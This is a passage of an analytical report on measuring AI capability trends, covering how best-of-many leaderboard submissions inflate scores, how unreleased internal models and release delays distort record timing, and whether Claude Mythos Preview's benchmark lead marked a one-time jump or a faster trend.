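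Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if all the versions of a model are equally good. In the simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of its comparisons. The researchers also submitted several private versions to the real leaderboard and found that a company could gain an advantage even by submitting identical or almost identical models.

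Selection of this kind can create a false acceleration only if the number of versions tested grows. If every developer always tested ten versions, all the scores would be too high by a similar amount and the trend would stay the same. Even when the number grows, each added version raises the best score by less. With normally distributed errors, the best of ten equally good versions scores on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred scores 2.5. The larger danger is that a company catches up on a leaderboard by testing more versions, which can add a record where there was no improvement.

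### Models that stay inside the company

Release dates also lag behind what labs can do. Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the company's documentation. Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic was testing the model, after a data leak revealed its existence. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but gave access only to selected partners, because it could find and exploit security flaws. The public first got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

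In between, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which the company's own chart showed trailing the unreleased Mythos Preview (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). A public record series for April therefore understates what Anthropic had already built.

Some models are never released publicly. In August 2026 Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work but that it had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The company called it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", the model behind Fable 5 (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

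A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it doesn't affect a test for acceleration, because the time between records stays the same. A growing delay makes records appear further apart. If a lab beats its own best model every 60 days but holds each new model ten days longer than the last, the public sees a record only every 70 days. A shrinking delay makes records appear closer together, which can look like acceleration. Outsiders rarely know the internal dates, so they usually can't correct for either effect.

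### Was Mythos Preview a jump or a new trend?

Anthropic (2026) called Mythos Preview "a striking leap" over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On the company's own version of the ECI, Mythos Preview scored well above the line that earlier Claude models had followed closely. Either this was a one-time jump from an unusual model, or the line had become steeper.

One model isn't enough to tell the two apart. Anthropic fitted trend lines that bend at an earlier model, and the size of the speedup depended on which model it chose. The pace after the bend was 1.9 times as fast with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast with the bend at Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview. A later bend leaves fewer models after it, so the new slope depends more on a single score.

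The jump was also much smaller when measured against the whole field. Epoch AI's September data don't include Mythos Preview, but *How good is Mythos?* estimated its score on the public ECI from Anthropic's published benchmark results. The estimate was 160.4 with Epoch AI's benchmarks and 161.5 with a slightly different selection. These scores put the model one to two months ahead of the general trend, compared with five to seven months on Anthropic's chart. METR's estimate of the acceleration also fell, from 1.9 to 1.4, when other developers were included.

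Even a lead of one or two months could come from the choice of date. *How good is Mythos?* points out that other models enter the trend on the day they become generally available, while Mythos Preview enters on the day it was announced. The trend line that Epoch AI published in September gives an expected score of 159.5 on 7 April and 162.0 on 9 June, so a score of 160.4 or 161.5 is above the line on the first date and below it on the second.

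The date assigned to Mythos Preview also changes the record list. If it is 7 April, the model adds a record between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, and the Laplace statistic rises from 1.89 to 2.16. If it is 24 February and the early version was already as good, the model replaces GPT-5.4 Pro's record instead of adding one, and the statistic stays at 1.89.

The jump was larger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval from 3 to 13 months. *How good is Mythos?* had earlier found a lead of less than a month on such tasks. According to Epoch AI, some of the first evaluations used a weaker early version, and several of the benchmarks were too close to saturation to show the difference. An exceptional result in one field therefore needn't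 mean an equally exceptional rise in general ability.

Later models offer a better test, because they should stay a constant distance above the old line after a one-time jump but move further above it if the trend has become steeper. Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, was almost exactly on the old line. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi took this as a sign that Mythos Preview owed its lead to its larger size, and thought Anthropic had probably also waited longer than usual before evaluating it.

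In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview, and concluded that the gains weren't compounding. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on the company's index, against 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. A gain of 2.4 points in 63 days is about 14 points a year, close to the old pace. But the 95 per cent intervals around the two scores are about 7 and 8 points wide, and a doubled pace would have added only another 2.4 points in that time, so it was too early in June to tell whether the gains were compounding.

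By early September, it should have been easier to tell a one-time jump from a faster pace. If the pace had doubled in April, new models would have been more than five points further above the old line. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was above the line by about the same margin as other recent Mythos models, and called the April jump "a one-time event". Opus 5, released in July, scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, which suggests that the improvement had spread beyond the Mythos models and that size was not the whole explanation.

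Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on the public ECI in November. That is a rise of 21 to 23 points a year from Mythos Preview's estimated score in April, compared with 14 points a year for the reasoning-model trend. The scores come from different versions of the index, and most of the excess over the trend comes from this one model. But if Anthropic keeps making a large jump every six months or so, the trend will be faster, even if each jump looks like a one-time event when it happens.
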